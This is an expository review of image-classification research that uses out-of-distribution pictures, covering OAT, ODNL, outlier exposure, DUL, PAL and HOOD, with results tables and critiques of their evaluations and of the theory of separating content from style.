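In *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) propose OAT, a method that adds pictures of unknown classes with uniform labels to the training set. They argue that these pictures share misleading features with the target pictures. If a classifier associates grass with dogs, for example, training it on a picture of a fox in grass with a uniform label weakens that association.

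They make the argument precise for a classifier with two classes and two features. Feature z₁ is a good guide to the class and z₂ is a misleading one, and the classifier gives class 1 the probability σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. In the OOD pictures, z₁ averages zero and varies little, while z₂ varies widely. A uniform label is ½. If the classifier hardly uses z₁ yet, the average gradients of the loss on the OOD pictures are

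for w₂: E[(σ(w₂z₂) − ½)·z₂]

for w₁: E[σ(w₂z₂) − ½]·E[z₁] = 0.

When w₂ is positive, the two factors in the first line always have the same sign, so the gradient is positive and training lowers w₂. When w₂ is negative, training raises it. So the weight on the misleading feature moves towards zero, while the weight on the good feature does not change.

The good feature also loses weight once the classifier relies on it, but more slowly. Lee and colleagues derive this for adversarial training, where the network learns from pictures that an attack has altered. They therefore multiply the loss on OOD pictures by a factor α to balance it with the loss on target pictures.

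The argument also assumes that the OOD pictures lack the good feature. A fox has a muzzle much like a dog's, so a uniform label on foxes could teach the classifier to ignore muzzles. Lee and colleagues mostly avoided such cases in their main tests. They started with a collection of 80 million small web images and kept those that a separate classifier most confidently rated as OOD.

The next table gives their results for ordinary training, as the percentage of test pictures classified correctly. "Few" means 2,500 labelled pictures for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet. They shrank the ImageNet pictures to 64 by 64 pixels.

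| Target | OOD pictures | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 65.4 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 68.6 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Characters from *The Simpsons* | 70.1 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Web images | 72.5 | 95.2 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | None | 37.9 | 86.9 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Objects without backgrounds (VisDA-17) | 36.2 | 86.7 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Places | 41.8 | 88.4 |
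| Ten ImageNet classes | Other ImageNet classes | 42.2 | 87.9 |

The gains are large when labelled pictures are scarce and about a percentage point or less otherwise. Half of each OAT batch was OOD pictures, while the baseline used batches of the same size with only target pictures. The OAT networks were therefore trained on each target picture half as often, yet they still did better in most tests. The figures are averages of five runs. Like those of Chen and colleagues, they are based on the highest test accuracy reached during training, not the accuracy at the end.

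In Chen and colleagues' experiments, FlexMatch's accuracy fell by almost 10 points when house numbers made up half of its unlabelled pictures. In a different set-up, adding house numbers with uniform labels raised accuracy by 3 points when labelled pictures were scarce and made no difference otherwise. The two set-ups differ in many ways, including the number of labelled pictures (40 against 2,500), so the uniform labels may not explain the whole difference in results.

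VisDA-17 lowered accuracy slightly, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict whether a given OOD collection will help. The benefit also depends on the target data. When the ten ImageNet classes were all breeds of dog, OAT brought no gain with the full set of small pictures, but it raised accuracy from 81.2 to 83.2 per cent with pictures of 160 by 160 pixels. Lee and colleagues suggest that shrinking the pictures had removed many of the details that distinguish the breeds. This may have left the network with too few features to benefit from OAT, which helps networks that rely on too many.

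In adversarial training, OAT also attacks the OOD pictures and still gives them uniform labels. The table compares accuracy with and without OAT on unaltered pictures and under two attacks, PGD and AutoAttack. PGD repeatedly makes small changes to a picture that raise the network's loss, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

| Target | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5 → 86.6 | 49.9 → 56.8 | 48.3 → 50.0 |
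| CIFAR-100 | 61.4 → 61.5 | 24.7 → 30.0 | 22.8 → 25.4 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 82.8 → 81.9 | 48.8 → 59.0 | 48.3 → 53.8 |

The gains under AutoAttack measure robustness better, because a defence can do well against one attack without stopping others. On CIFAR-10, raising α from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD by 2 points but lowered it by 1.4 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. A developer who tested only against PGD would set α too high.

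### Random labels

Giving random labels to pictures of unknown classes has helped most when some of the training labels are already wrong, as they often are when developers collect them cheaply. Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, added such pictures to CIFAR-10 and gave each a fixed random label. When the CIFAR-10 labels were correct, the added pictures did harm, which faded as their number grew. When 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, adding enough pictures raised accuracy above the level of ordinary training.

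As a control, they added randomly labelled pictures of the known classes, which lowered accuracy whether or not the original labels were clean. Pictures of unknown classes, labelled the same way, did no harm. If dogs are a known class and foxes are not, a random label on a dog contradicts the correctly labelled dogs, whereas a random label on a fox interferes less with what the network learns about dogs.

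Wei and colleagues attribute the benefit to the network's limited capacity to memorise. A network normally learns the general pattern first and memorises the wrong labels later. A large set of fox pictures with random labels gives it more to memorise, so it fits the wrong labels on dogs and cats more slowly. This fits their measurements, in which the loss on the mislabelled training pictures stayed higher when the added set was larger.

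A network can eventually memorise a finite set of fixed labels, so the method, ODNL, draws new ones in every pass through the data. It multiplies the loss on the added pictures by a weight η and adds the result to the ordinary loss. The added term acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The table compares training with and without ODNL, averaged over five runs.

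| Wrong labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent, at random | 86.9 → 91.1 | 64.9 → 68.8 |
| 50 per cent, at random | 69.5 → 82.5 | 48.6 → 54.1 |
| 40 per cent of each affected class, always as the same other class | 78.3 → 90.0 | 48.8 → 58.6 |
| 40 per cent, more often on difficult pictures | 68.4 → 85.4 | 53.9 → 62.5 |

The gains shrink when the baseline already handles wrong labels well. With JoCoR, which trains two networks together and encourages them to agree, ODNL added 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, and only half a point on CIFAR-100. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures with real labelling errors, ODNL raised the best accuracy from 70.2 per cent with ordinary training to 72.5, and from 74.3 with DivideMix, a stronger method, to 74.9.

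In another test, Wei and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with pictures from CIFAR-100, so a picture from an unknown class might be labelled "dog". Adding more pictures from unknown classes through ODNL raised accuracy from 88.5 to 91.5 per cent. The two sets of unknown pictures came from different sources, and the labels were fixed in the first set but kept changing in the second.

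Uniform labels did much less to counter wrong training labels. With 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, accuracy was 77.9 per cent with ordinary training, 78.1 with uniform labels on the added pictures and 86.3 with random labels that kept changing. Since both kinds of label push the network the same way on average, Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to how the push from random labels varies from step to step. They argue that this variation leads the network to a solution where small changes in its parameters hardly affect the loss, and such solutions often work better on new pictures.

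That result is hard to reconcile with another by Lee and colleagues. They replaced all the true CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and found that OAT kept the network from memorising them, which suggests that uniform labels should also protect against wrong labels. But Lee and colleagues measured training error when random labels left no real pattern to learn, while Wei and colleagues measured test accuracy when most labels were correct.

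### Training a classifier to be unsure

Uniform labels had an earlier use in OOD detection. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure in 2018, which trains a classifier to be unsure about a collection of auxiliary OOD pictures so that it will also be unsure about unknown classes it meets in use. For K classes, the loss is

average of −log p(correct class) over ID pictures + λ · average of −(1/K)·Σ log p(class) over OOD pictures.

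OAT uses this same loss in ordinary training. It is meant to improve accuracy on known classes, while outlier exposure is meant to make unknown classes easier to flag.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, measured both the benefit to detection and a harm that earlier tests had tended to miss. They judged detection by the false positive rate at 95 per cent (FPR95), which is the share of unknown-class pictures that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of ID pictures. They also added random noise to the test pictures of known classes, which makes them benign OOD data, and measured accuracy on those. Their own remedy, DUL, is in the last row for each target.

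| Target | Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.1 | 87.4 | 42.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 96.0 | 72.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | 96.0 | 88.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 81.0 | 56.0 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 80.2 | 45.5 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | DUL | 81.3 | 56.3 | 12.5 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Ordinary | 85.2 | 74.8 | 58.2 |
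| 200 ImageNet classes | Outlier exposure | 84.9 | 74.8 | 53.6 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | DUL | 85.7 | 75.6 | 49.1 |

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure greatly improved detection and hardly changed accuracy on clean pictures, but it lowered accuracy on noisy ones by almost 15 points. A developer who tested only on clean pictures would not notice the drop.

The drop in accuracy varied. With a different auxiliary collection, accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures fell by only 7 points, though FPR95 was higher, at 11.6 per cent. On the ImageNet classes, accuracy hardly fell and detection improved little. These figures cover a single kind of noise, so they don't measure how outlier exposure affects accuracy on sketches or night-time photographs.

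Zhang and colleagues explain the cost by the resemblance between the two kinds of OOD data. To a network that has seen only clean photographs, a noisy dog and a fox are both unfamiliar, so training it to be unsure about one may make it unsure about the other. They prove a lower bound on the average loss on benign data:

loss on benign data ≥ C − √2·(U − log K)^½ − 2d.

U is the average uniform-label loss on malign data, d measures how differently classifiers of the chosen type can behave on the two kinds of data, and C is a constant that depends on the classifier type and the data. Outlier exposure lowers U towards its minimum, log K. For the fox in the three-class example, U is 1.42 and the middle term is about 0.8. If the network becomes completely unsure about the fox, that term falls to zero and the bound rises by about 0.8. If d is also small, the loss on benign data must be high.

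But the bound applies to loss, and a high loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer. If a network assigns a noisy picture of a dog 40 per cent for "dog" and 30 per cent each for "cat" and "horse", its loss is fairly high but it still gets the class right. The bound helps explain why confidence falls on noisy pictures, but the evidence that accuracy falls comes from the experiments.

In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues varied λ, the weight of the OOD pictures in the loss.

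| λ | Errors on noisy pictures | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 35.2 |
| 0.0005 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.005 | 15.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 18.5 | 5.6 |

The smallest weight gave most of the benefit. Making λ a thousand times larger raised the error by 5 points and lowered FPR95 by less than 3. For a related method, which trains a measure called energy to separate known from unknown pictures, a very small weight lowered FPR95 from 20.6 to 14.7 per cent without raising the error. The errors in this test are lower than in the main one, even without outlier exposure, so the exact increase in error at a given weight is uncertain.

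Lee and colleagues' adversarial results suggest a possible way to avoid this drawback. Attacked pictures of dogs are also benign OOD data, and uniform labels on unknown classes raised accuracy on them. But in that experiment the network also trained on attacked pictures of known classes with their correct labels, so its training favored confident predictions for altered dogs and uncertain ones for altered foxes. Training on noisy pictures of known classes might give similar protection against noise.

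### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL) starts with a classifier that has already learned the known classes. The network's outputs serve as amounts of evidence for each class, and each class's probability is its share of the total. Evidence of 70, 20 and 10 for "dog", "cat" and "horse" gives probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and so does evidence of 7, 2 and 1. The second set contains less evidence, so its probabilities are less certain. Zhang and colleagues call this uncertainty about the probabilities "distributional uncertainty" and use it to flag unknown classes.

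DUL fine-tunes the classifier with three losses:

1. The ordinary loss keeps it accurate on labelled pictures.
2. A second loss raises distributional uncertainty on each auxiliary OOD picture until it exceeds its starting value by a set margin.
3. A third penalises any change in the class probabilities for that picture.

The classifier can therefore still give a fox a 70 per cent probability of being a dog while the evidence behind that probability weakens. If the evidence also weakens for noisy pictures of dogs, the detector may flag some of them, but the classifier still names them correctly. Outlier exposure doesn't allow this, because it flattens the probabilities that the classifier uses to name the class. When Zhang and colleagues added their third loss to outlier exposure, accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures recovered to 87.4 per cent, but FPR95 rose from 6.6 to 29.6 per cent.

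DUL matched or beat ordinary training on noisy pictures in all three settings, although its CIFAR-100 result varied by more than 3 points between runs. DUL still needs auxiliary OOD pictures, and accuracy on noisy pictures of dogs doesn't measure how many of them the detector rejects as unknown.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the more basic objection that being uncertain about an input is not the same as the input being OOD. A classifier can be unsure about an image from a known class, such as a dog half hidden behind a cat, and it can be sure that a fox is a dog when foxes are not among its classes. They argue that neither outlier exposure nor methods that represent the model's uncertainty about itself remove this mismatch. If they are right, DUL may reduce the damage to accuracy without fully solving the detection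 problem.

### Paying to label unknown classes

In active learning, a developer chooses which unlabelled pictures to pay people to label, usually over several rounds. When the collection contains unknown classes, the developer ends up paying for some pictures that annotators can only mark "unknown". Most methods try to avoid these pictures as waste, but in *Not All Out-of-Distribution Data Are Harmful to Open-Set Active Learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) deliberately choose some of them for labelling.

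The PAL method trains a classifier for the known classes and a detector that separates known from unknown. In each round, it selects 1,500 pictures to be labeled. In the first round, it chooses 300 that it rates as probably known and 1,200 as probably unknown. In later rounds, it chooses 1,450 probably known and 50 probably unknown. The unknown pictures train the detector, which then finds more known-class pictures for training the classifier.

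PAL's early labelling choices seem to help later. Over all rounds on CIFAR-10, 40.3 per cent of the pictures PAL chose for labelling were from unknown classes, compared with 52.2 per cent for LfOSA, which tries to choose only pictures from known classes. With 20 known classes from CIFAR-100, both methods had an accuracy of 45.6 per cent after the first round. By the ninth, PAL had reached 69.4 per cent and LfOSA 66.1 per cent, while choosing pictures at random gave 56.7 per cent.

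PAL also scores pictures differently from LfOSA, which may explain much of its lead. Yang and colleagues tried three versions of PAL in which they replaced one part of the score with a standard alternative. These versions reached 64.7 to 66.2 per cent, about the same as LfOSA.

In *Revisiting Unknowns*, Zong, Chi and colleagues (2026) also train the classifier on the purchased unknown pictures. In a preliminary test with 40 known and 60 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, adding a second output to the network that learned the true names of the unknown classes raised accuracy on the known classes. Oliver and colleagues similarly found that pre-training on correctly labelled pictures of other classes helped. Zong and colleagues found that merging all the unknown pictures into one "unknown" class worked less well, and they warn that it may even hinder learning.

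In practice, annotators mark a picture from an unknown class only as "unknown", so its true class isn't available. Zong and colleagues estimate the classes by grouping the labelled pictures by the similarity of their CLIP features, then treat each group of unknown pictures as a class. The table gives final accuracy on the known classes for three ways of using the pictures marked unknown.

| Use of the unknown pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
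|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the classifier's training | 95.9 | 67.5 | 60.4 |
| Merged into one class | 97.2 | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Divided into estimated classes | 97.5 | 72.1 | 64.0 |

Training with the estimated classes worked best, but putting all the unknown pictures in a single "unknown" class gave three fifths to four fifths of the gain. This result doesn't fit the warning drawn from the preliminary test, which used a smaller network. For a developer who has already paid for the labels, training on the unknown pictures seems to matter more than working out which classes they belong to.

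## How does separating content from style sort the two kinds?

Zong and colleagues paid annotators to find pictures of unknown classes. Huang and colleagues, who introduced the terms benign and malign with their method HOOD, instead make artificial examples of both kinds from pictures the developer already has. They train a network to describe each picture in two parts, one for content and one for style. They then alter the style to make a benign picture or the content to make a malign one.

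### Learning two descriptions of a picture

In HOOD's causal diagram, content and style together produce the picture. Content also determines the class label, and style determines the domain label. Few datasets have domain labels, so Huang and colleagues create them by picking four alterations at random from RandAugment, a standard pool of image transformations, and using the type of alteration as the label. Unaltered pictures get a fifth label.

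The network has five parts:

1. A content encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, its content features.
2. A style encoder turns the same picture into a second list, its style features.
3. A class classifier predicts the class from the content features.
4. A domain classifier predicts the alteration from the style features.
5. A decoder rebuilds the picture from both lists, so that together they keep most of what was in it.

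Training maximises

log q(y | c) − log q(d | c) + log q(d | s) − log q(y | s) + log p(x | c, s) − K_c − K_s.

Here c and s are the content and style features of picture x, y is its class and d is its domain label. Each q is the probability a classifier gives the correct label. The first and third terms reward content that predicts the class and style that predicts the alteration. The second and fourth penalise content that predicts the alteration and style that predicts the class. The fifth rewards rebuilding the picture accurately, and K_c and K_s measure how much the distributions of c and s differ from standard bell curves.

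Suppose the picture shows a blurred dog, and the content features give "dog" a probability of 90 per cent. If the domain classifier detects the blur from those features and gives it a probability of 80 per cent, the first two terms add up to 0.12. If it gives the blur only 20 per cent, the same as guessing at random among five labels, they add up to 1.50. Training therefore favours content features that don't reveal the blur.

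However, the penalty doesn't stop once the classifier is reduced to guessing. At 1 per cent the two terms add up to 4.50, but a classifier that almost always rules out the right alteration is also getting information about it. The domain classifier applied to content is also the one that learns from style, so content features could carry the blur in a form that this classifier can't detect but another could. Huang and colleagues checked the separation by giving content features to the domain classifier and style features to the class classifier, and neither could predict its label. Training new classifiers on the features would have been a stricter test.

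Unlabelled pictures get their class from a pseudo-label with a confidence threshold of 95 per cent, as in FixMatch. Those below the threshold train only the domain classifier, while the rest train both classifiers. The domain classifier can learn what blur looks like from a blurred fox as well as from a blurred dog, so even malign pictures have some use.

### Changing one part and holding the other

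After 100,000 training steps, HOOD adds a small change e to each picture. For a benign picture, it looks for the change that minimises

distance(content of x, content of x + e) − loss(style of x + e, d).

The first part keeps the content features where they were. The second raises the domain classifier's loss, so that it no longer recognises the original style. For a malign picture, the roles are reversed:

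distance(style of x, style of x + e) − loss(content of x + e, y).

In both cases, HOOD finds e in 15 steps of projected gradient descent, the technique behind the PGD attack, and keeps the size of e below 0.03. In domain adaptation, HOOD instead lowers the loss for the target's domain label, which moves labelled photographs towards the style of the sketches.

The benign version of a dog photograph keeps the label "dog" and joins the labelled training data, while the malign version becomes an example of something unknown.

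### One test per class

To learn from such examples, HOOD needs a classifier that can answer "none of these". It uses a one-vs-all classifier, which has a separate yes-or-no test for each class. Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turn the network's score z_k for class k into the probability of a yes:

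p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k)).

For a picture of class y, the loss is

−log p_y − Σ log(1 − p_k), summed over all classes k other than y.

Suppose a fox gets the scores in the first row of the table. An ordinary classifier compares the scores with each other, while the one-vs-all tests evaluate each score separately.

| | Dog | Cat | Horse | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1 | −3 | −5 | −5 |
| Ordinary classifier | 85.3% | 11.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
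| One-vs-all tests | 26.9% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The ordinary classifier labels the fox a dog with fairly high confidence, while all four tests reject it. But the formula doesn't guarantee a low score for a fox. If the test for dogs was trained with only cats, horses and cows as negative examples, it may accept anything with a muzzle and pointed ears. HOOD's malign pictures are meant to supply negative examples closer to real dogs.

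Padhy and colleagues found that one-vs-all classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones on corrupted CIFAR pictures, and that their confidence matched their accuracy better. One variant, which scores a picture by its distance from the centre of a class, gave the best match but was poor at detecting unknown classes, so better confidence estimates don't always bring better detection. Its scores for pictures from unknown classes overlapped with its scores for misclassified pictures from known classes.

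### Results in three tasks

Huang and colleagues first tested HOOD on detecting unknown classes, with 100 labelled pictures per class. They used CIFAR-10 or house numbers as the known data and six other collections as the unknown data. HOOD had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 12 pairings, and its scores ranged from 79 to 91 per cent. A detector based on the ordinary classifier's highest probability scored 47 to 57 per cent, about the same as guessing. The closest rival was OpenGAN, which also generates difficult artificial examples of unknown data. HOOD beat it by only about 0.8 points on average.

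The second task was semi-supervised learning with unknown classes among the 20,000 unlabelled pictures. The known classes were the six animals of CIFAR-10 or 60 classes of CIFAR-100. If HOOD classifies an unlabelled picture as unknown, it leaves the picture out of the pseudo-labelled data. The table compares its accuracy with that of T2T and OpenMatch (Saito, Kim and Saenko, 2021), which also keep unknown classes out. The corrupted test pictures have added noise, blur and similar distortions.

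| Known data, labels per class | Clean: OpenMatch | Clean: T2T | Clean: HOOD | Corrupted: OpenMatch | Corrupted: T2T | Corrupted: HOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 84.1 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 44.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 85.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 | 42.9 | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 400 | 87.9 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 45.8 | 49.9 | 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 | 65.8 | 65.2 | 66.4 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 40.8 |
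| CIFAR-100, 100 | 68.5 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 36.5 | 39.6 | 41.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 72.9 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 38.6 | 41.4 | 43.7 |

With 400 labels per class on CIFAR-10, HOOD was 1.7 points behind OpenMatch on clean pictures and 5 points ahead on corrupted ones. The first gap could be chance, since the figures average three runs and HOOD's standard deviation was 2.7 points, but the second is too large for that. Both methods use one-vs-all tests, so those don't explain HOOD's lead. Learning to ignore style might explain it, but T2T, which doesn't separate content from style, came within a point of HOOD in the same test. Corruption still lowered HOOD's score by more than 35 points.

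OpenMatch may perform better than this comparison suggests. Saito and colleagues report an error rate of 10.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 with 300 labelled pictures, 50 for each of the six animals. This is an accuracy of 89.6 per cent, compared with 84.1 in the table. The two set-ups may differ in their unlabelled pictures, but the gap in accuracy is larger than any between HOOD and OpenMatch in the table.

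Huang and colleagues also give no figure for training on the labelled pictures alone, so their results don't show how much any method gained from the unlabelled ones. Saito and colleagues found that labelled-only training reached 80.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class. HOOD scored well above that, but two of the older methods that Huang and colleagues tested, UASD and DS3L, reached only 76.7 and 78.8 per cent.

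The third task was open-set domain adaptation. On Office, which shows office objects in three styles, HOOD did best in five of six pairings and beat STA, the strongest competing method, by about 1 point on average. Its gain was clearest on VisDA, where the labelled pictures are computer renderings and the target pictures are photographs. HOOD reached 72.4 per cent there, which Huang and colleagues report as 6 points above the next best method. For this task they started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and Saito and colleagues point out that such a network already has features that help distinguish unknown classes from known ones.

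HOOD also took longer to train than the methods it narrowly beat. On the same type of graphics card, it took 11.4 hours for detection (OpenGAN took 7.8) and 12.4 hours for domain adaptation (STA took 9.1).

### What each kind of artificial picture adds

Huang and colleagues then removed one component at a time. The detection test used CIFAR-10 as known data and photographs of scenes as unknown data, the semi-supervised test used clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and the adaptation test used VisDA. The table gives AUROC for detection and accuracy for the other two tests, with standard deviations.

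| Version of HOOD | Detection | Semi-supervised learning | Domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.1 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 2.7 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |
| Without malign pictures | 82.5 ± 2.2 | 85.4 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.2 |
| Without benign pictures | 86.0 ± 1.8 | 83.3 ± 2.0 | 66.3 ± 2.5 |
| Without either | 80.8 ± 0.8 | 81.1 ± 1.2 | 65.4 ± 1.2 |
| Without separating content and style | 84.9 ± 1.3 | 82.6 ± 1.1 | 64.6 ± 0.9 |

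Each kind of artificial picture helped most in a different task. Removing the malign pictures lowered detection performance by 3.6 points, but it lowered accuracy in the other two tasks by less than 1 point, well within the variation between runs. Removing the benign pictures hardly changed detection performance, but it lowered accuracy by 6.1 points in domain adaptation and 2.9 points in semi-supervised learning. The deviations in semi-supervised learning were 2.0 and 2.7, so the drop there could be due to chance.

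The separation itself mattered most in domain adaptation, where removing it lowered the score by 7.8 points, more than removing both kinds of artificial picture did. In detection, removing it lowered the score by only 1.2 points. The ablation includes no corrupted test pictures, so HOOD's lead on them remains unexplained.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues seems to contradict the table. In semi-supervised learning, adding the artificial malign pictures made accuracy drop suddenly, while adding the benign ones raised it above that of plain training. In the ablation, however, accuracy was 83.3 per cent with only the malign pictures added and 81.1 per cent with neither kind. Huang and colleagues don't state which label the malign pictures had when accuracy dropped. The label could explain the difference if an altered dog was still labelled "dog" in that experiment but counted as unknown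 in the ablation.

### Are the malign pictures malign?

A change of less than 0.03 may be too small to alter the content of a picture, though the formula doesn't specify how to measure the change. If the limit applies to each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, no value can change by more than about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital picture. If it applies to the combined length of all the changes, the typical change to a value in a CIFAR picture is a fraction of one step, too small for anyone to see. In either case, a person would normally still see a dog in the "malign" version of a dog picture.

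Huang and colleagues show malign pictures in which the object is almost unrecognisable, next to benign ones that have only turned purple or green or become sharper. But for those illustrations they raised the limit to 4.7, more than 150 times the value they used in training.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) suggests that attacks meant to fool a network can change a picture's content but usually don't. Three members of the research team classified CIFAR-10 pictures that had been altered by such an attack. Their average accuracy was about 90 per cent, assuming that they would have recognised every picture the network got right. Of the 2,629 pictures that fooled the network, the team judged 727 invalid because the attack had hidden the object or added signs of another one.

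Most of HOOD's malign pictures are probably benign by its own definition, since they show a familiar class with a small change in appearance, though the network now assigns them to a different class. They can still improve detection. If the test for dogs learns to reject pictures just outside the region that it used to accept, it accepts a smaller region, and a fox is more likely to fall outside it. Some unusual pictures of real dogs may fall outside it too. A fair evaluation would measure how many blurred or night-time pictures of dogs HOOD rejects, because its accuracy on corrupted pictures measures only whether it classifies them correctly.

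### How well does HOOD sort natural pictures?

Huang and colleagues don't report what share of natural benign pictures HOOD accepts or what share of natural malign ones it rejects. The nearest figures are average OOD scores, where 0 means known, 1 means unknown and HOOD rejects a picture at 0.5. Across the three tasks, benign pictures averaged 0.08 to 0.21 and malign ones 0.83 to 0.91. These averages are far apart, but they don't show how many pictures HOOD sorted wrongly. An average of 0.21 could mean that every benign picture scored 0.21 and was accepted, or that 21 per cent scored 1 and were rejected while the rest scored 0. It is also unclear which pictures count as benign in the detection and semi-supervised tests, since neither set-up includes natural pictures of known classes in a new style.

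The improvement looks more modest in a plot of the network's features. Without the separation of content and style, pictures of unknown classes lay inside the clusters of known ones. Huang and colleagues describe only a slight gap between the two when the separation is used.

One of the detection results suggests that HOOD reacts to style as well as content. When CIFAR-10 was the known data, one of the six "unknown" collections was photographs of dogs and another was photographs of birds. CIFAR-10 has a class for each, so unless Huang and colleagues removed those classes, which they don't mention doing, the photographs show familiar content in a new style. A detector that relied only on content should have had an AUROC near 50 per cent on them. HOOD's was 90.9 for the dogs, its highest on any collection, and 83.5 for the birds. These scores counted as successes in the experiment, even though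 HOOD was rejecting pictures that it should have accepted under the definition of benign data. The other detectors also scored highest on the dogs when CIFAR-10 was the known data, so the fault lies partly in the benchmark.

A novelty detector would avoid this mistake if it met the goal set by Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, which is to flag changes of content that matter for the task and ignore changes of style. Jaziri and colleagues point out that risks and remedies also differ among shifts of the same kind, so even sorting a picture correctly may not be enough to decide how to handle it.

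### When can a network recover content?

HOOD relies on its labels to separate content from style. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that unlabelled pictures alone can't identify the separate causes behind them without further assumptions. Suppose content and style are two independent numbers that each follow a standard bell curve. Then (content + style)/√2 and (content − style)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. A model built on these mixtures can produce exactly the same pictures as one built on the true causes, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them.

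They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. HOOD avoids the impossibility result because it uses two labels, the class and the alteration applied. But neither label necessarily captures what distinguishes a fox from a dog. The content encoder only has to separate the known classes, so it may give foxes the same features as dogs.

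Pairs of pictures can take the place of class labels. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, consider a picture x and an altered version x′ with the same content. They train an encoder g to minimise

average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first part makes the features of the two versions agree. H is entropy, which measures how widely the features spread over their range. Rewarding it keeps the encoder from giving every picture the same features. They prove that the best encoder keeps all the information about content and none about style except what the content reveals. Unlike HOOD's diagram, their model allows style to depend on content. For example, horses tend to appear in fields.

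The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect training. It also requires that content and style determine the picture smoothly and that both can be recovered from it. Every aspect of style must have some chance of changing between the two versions, and the developer must know how many numbers describe the content. With too few numbers the encoder loses some content, and with too many it also encodes style. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) reports that later work by Shrestha and Fu removes the need to know the number if training favours sparse features.

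In practice, the alterations determine what counts as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, trained encoders with different alterations, and measured how well a simple classifier could predict the class from the features, where a score of 1 is perfect.

| Alteration | Score for class |
|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 |
| Large crops | 0.28 |
| Rotation | 0.33 |
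| Colour distortion | 0.42 |
| Rotation and colour distortion | 0.59 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 |

None of these alterations is meant to change the class, so in theory the features should always have preserved it. With small crops alone, the features preserved the background colour perfectly, but the score for class was 0.14, which is what guessing among seven classes would give. The background colour is the same in both versions and easier to learn than the object's shape. When the researchers instead changed the scene before rendering it, for example by moving the object, the score for class was 1.00 every time.

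HOOD's class labels protect it from losing the known classes in this way, but its four alterations still determine what counts as style. It did worse with fewer than four and also with more, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the growing difficulty of telling the alterations apart. They acknowledge that existing alterations can't cover every style. An alteration can also accidentally change the class. If HOOD's alterations included half turns, it would train on an upside-down 6 labeled as a 6, although the image looks like a 9.

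When the two styles come from separate collections, such as photographs and sketches of different animals, there are no pairs. Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, prove that content and style can still be recovered if a small change in content and a small change in style alter the picture in perpendicular directions. Content and style need not be statistically independent. In a picture of two pixels, suppose a change of style brightens both equally, (1, 1), and a change of content brightens one and darkens the other by the same amount, (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular because the products of their matching numbers add up to zero. If the change of content only brightens the first pixel, (1, 0), the directions are not perpendicular, and the recovered style may contain traces of content, though content itself can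 still be recovered.

Their proof also assumes that content has the same distribution in every collection, so it doesn't cover sketches that include foxes when the photographs show only the four known animals, or sketches with a different share of dogs than the photographs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues avoid that assumption by working with pairs, but after recovering a picture's content, the system must still decide whether that content belongs to a known class.

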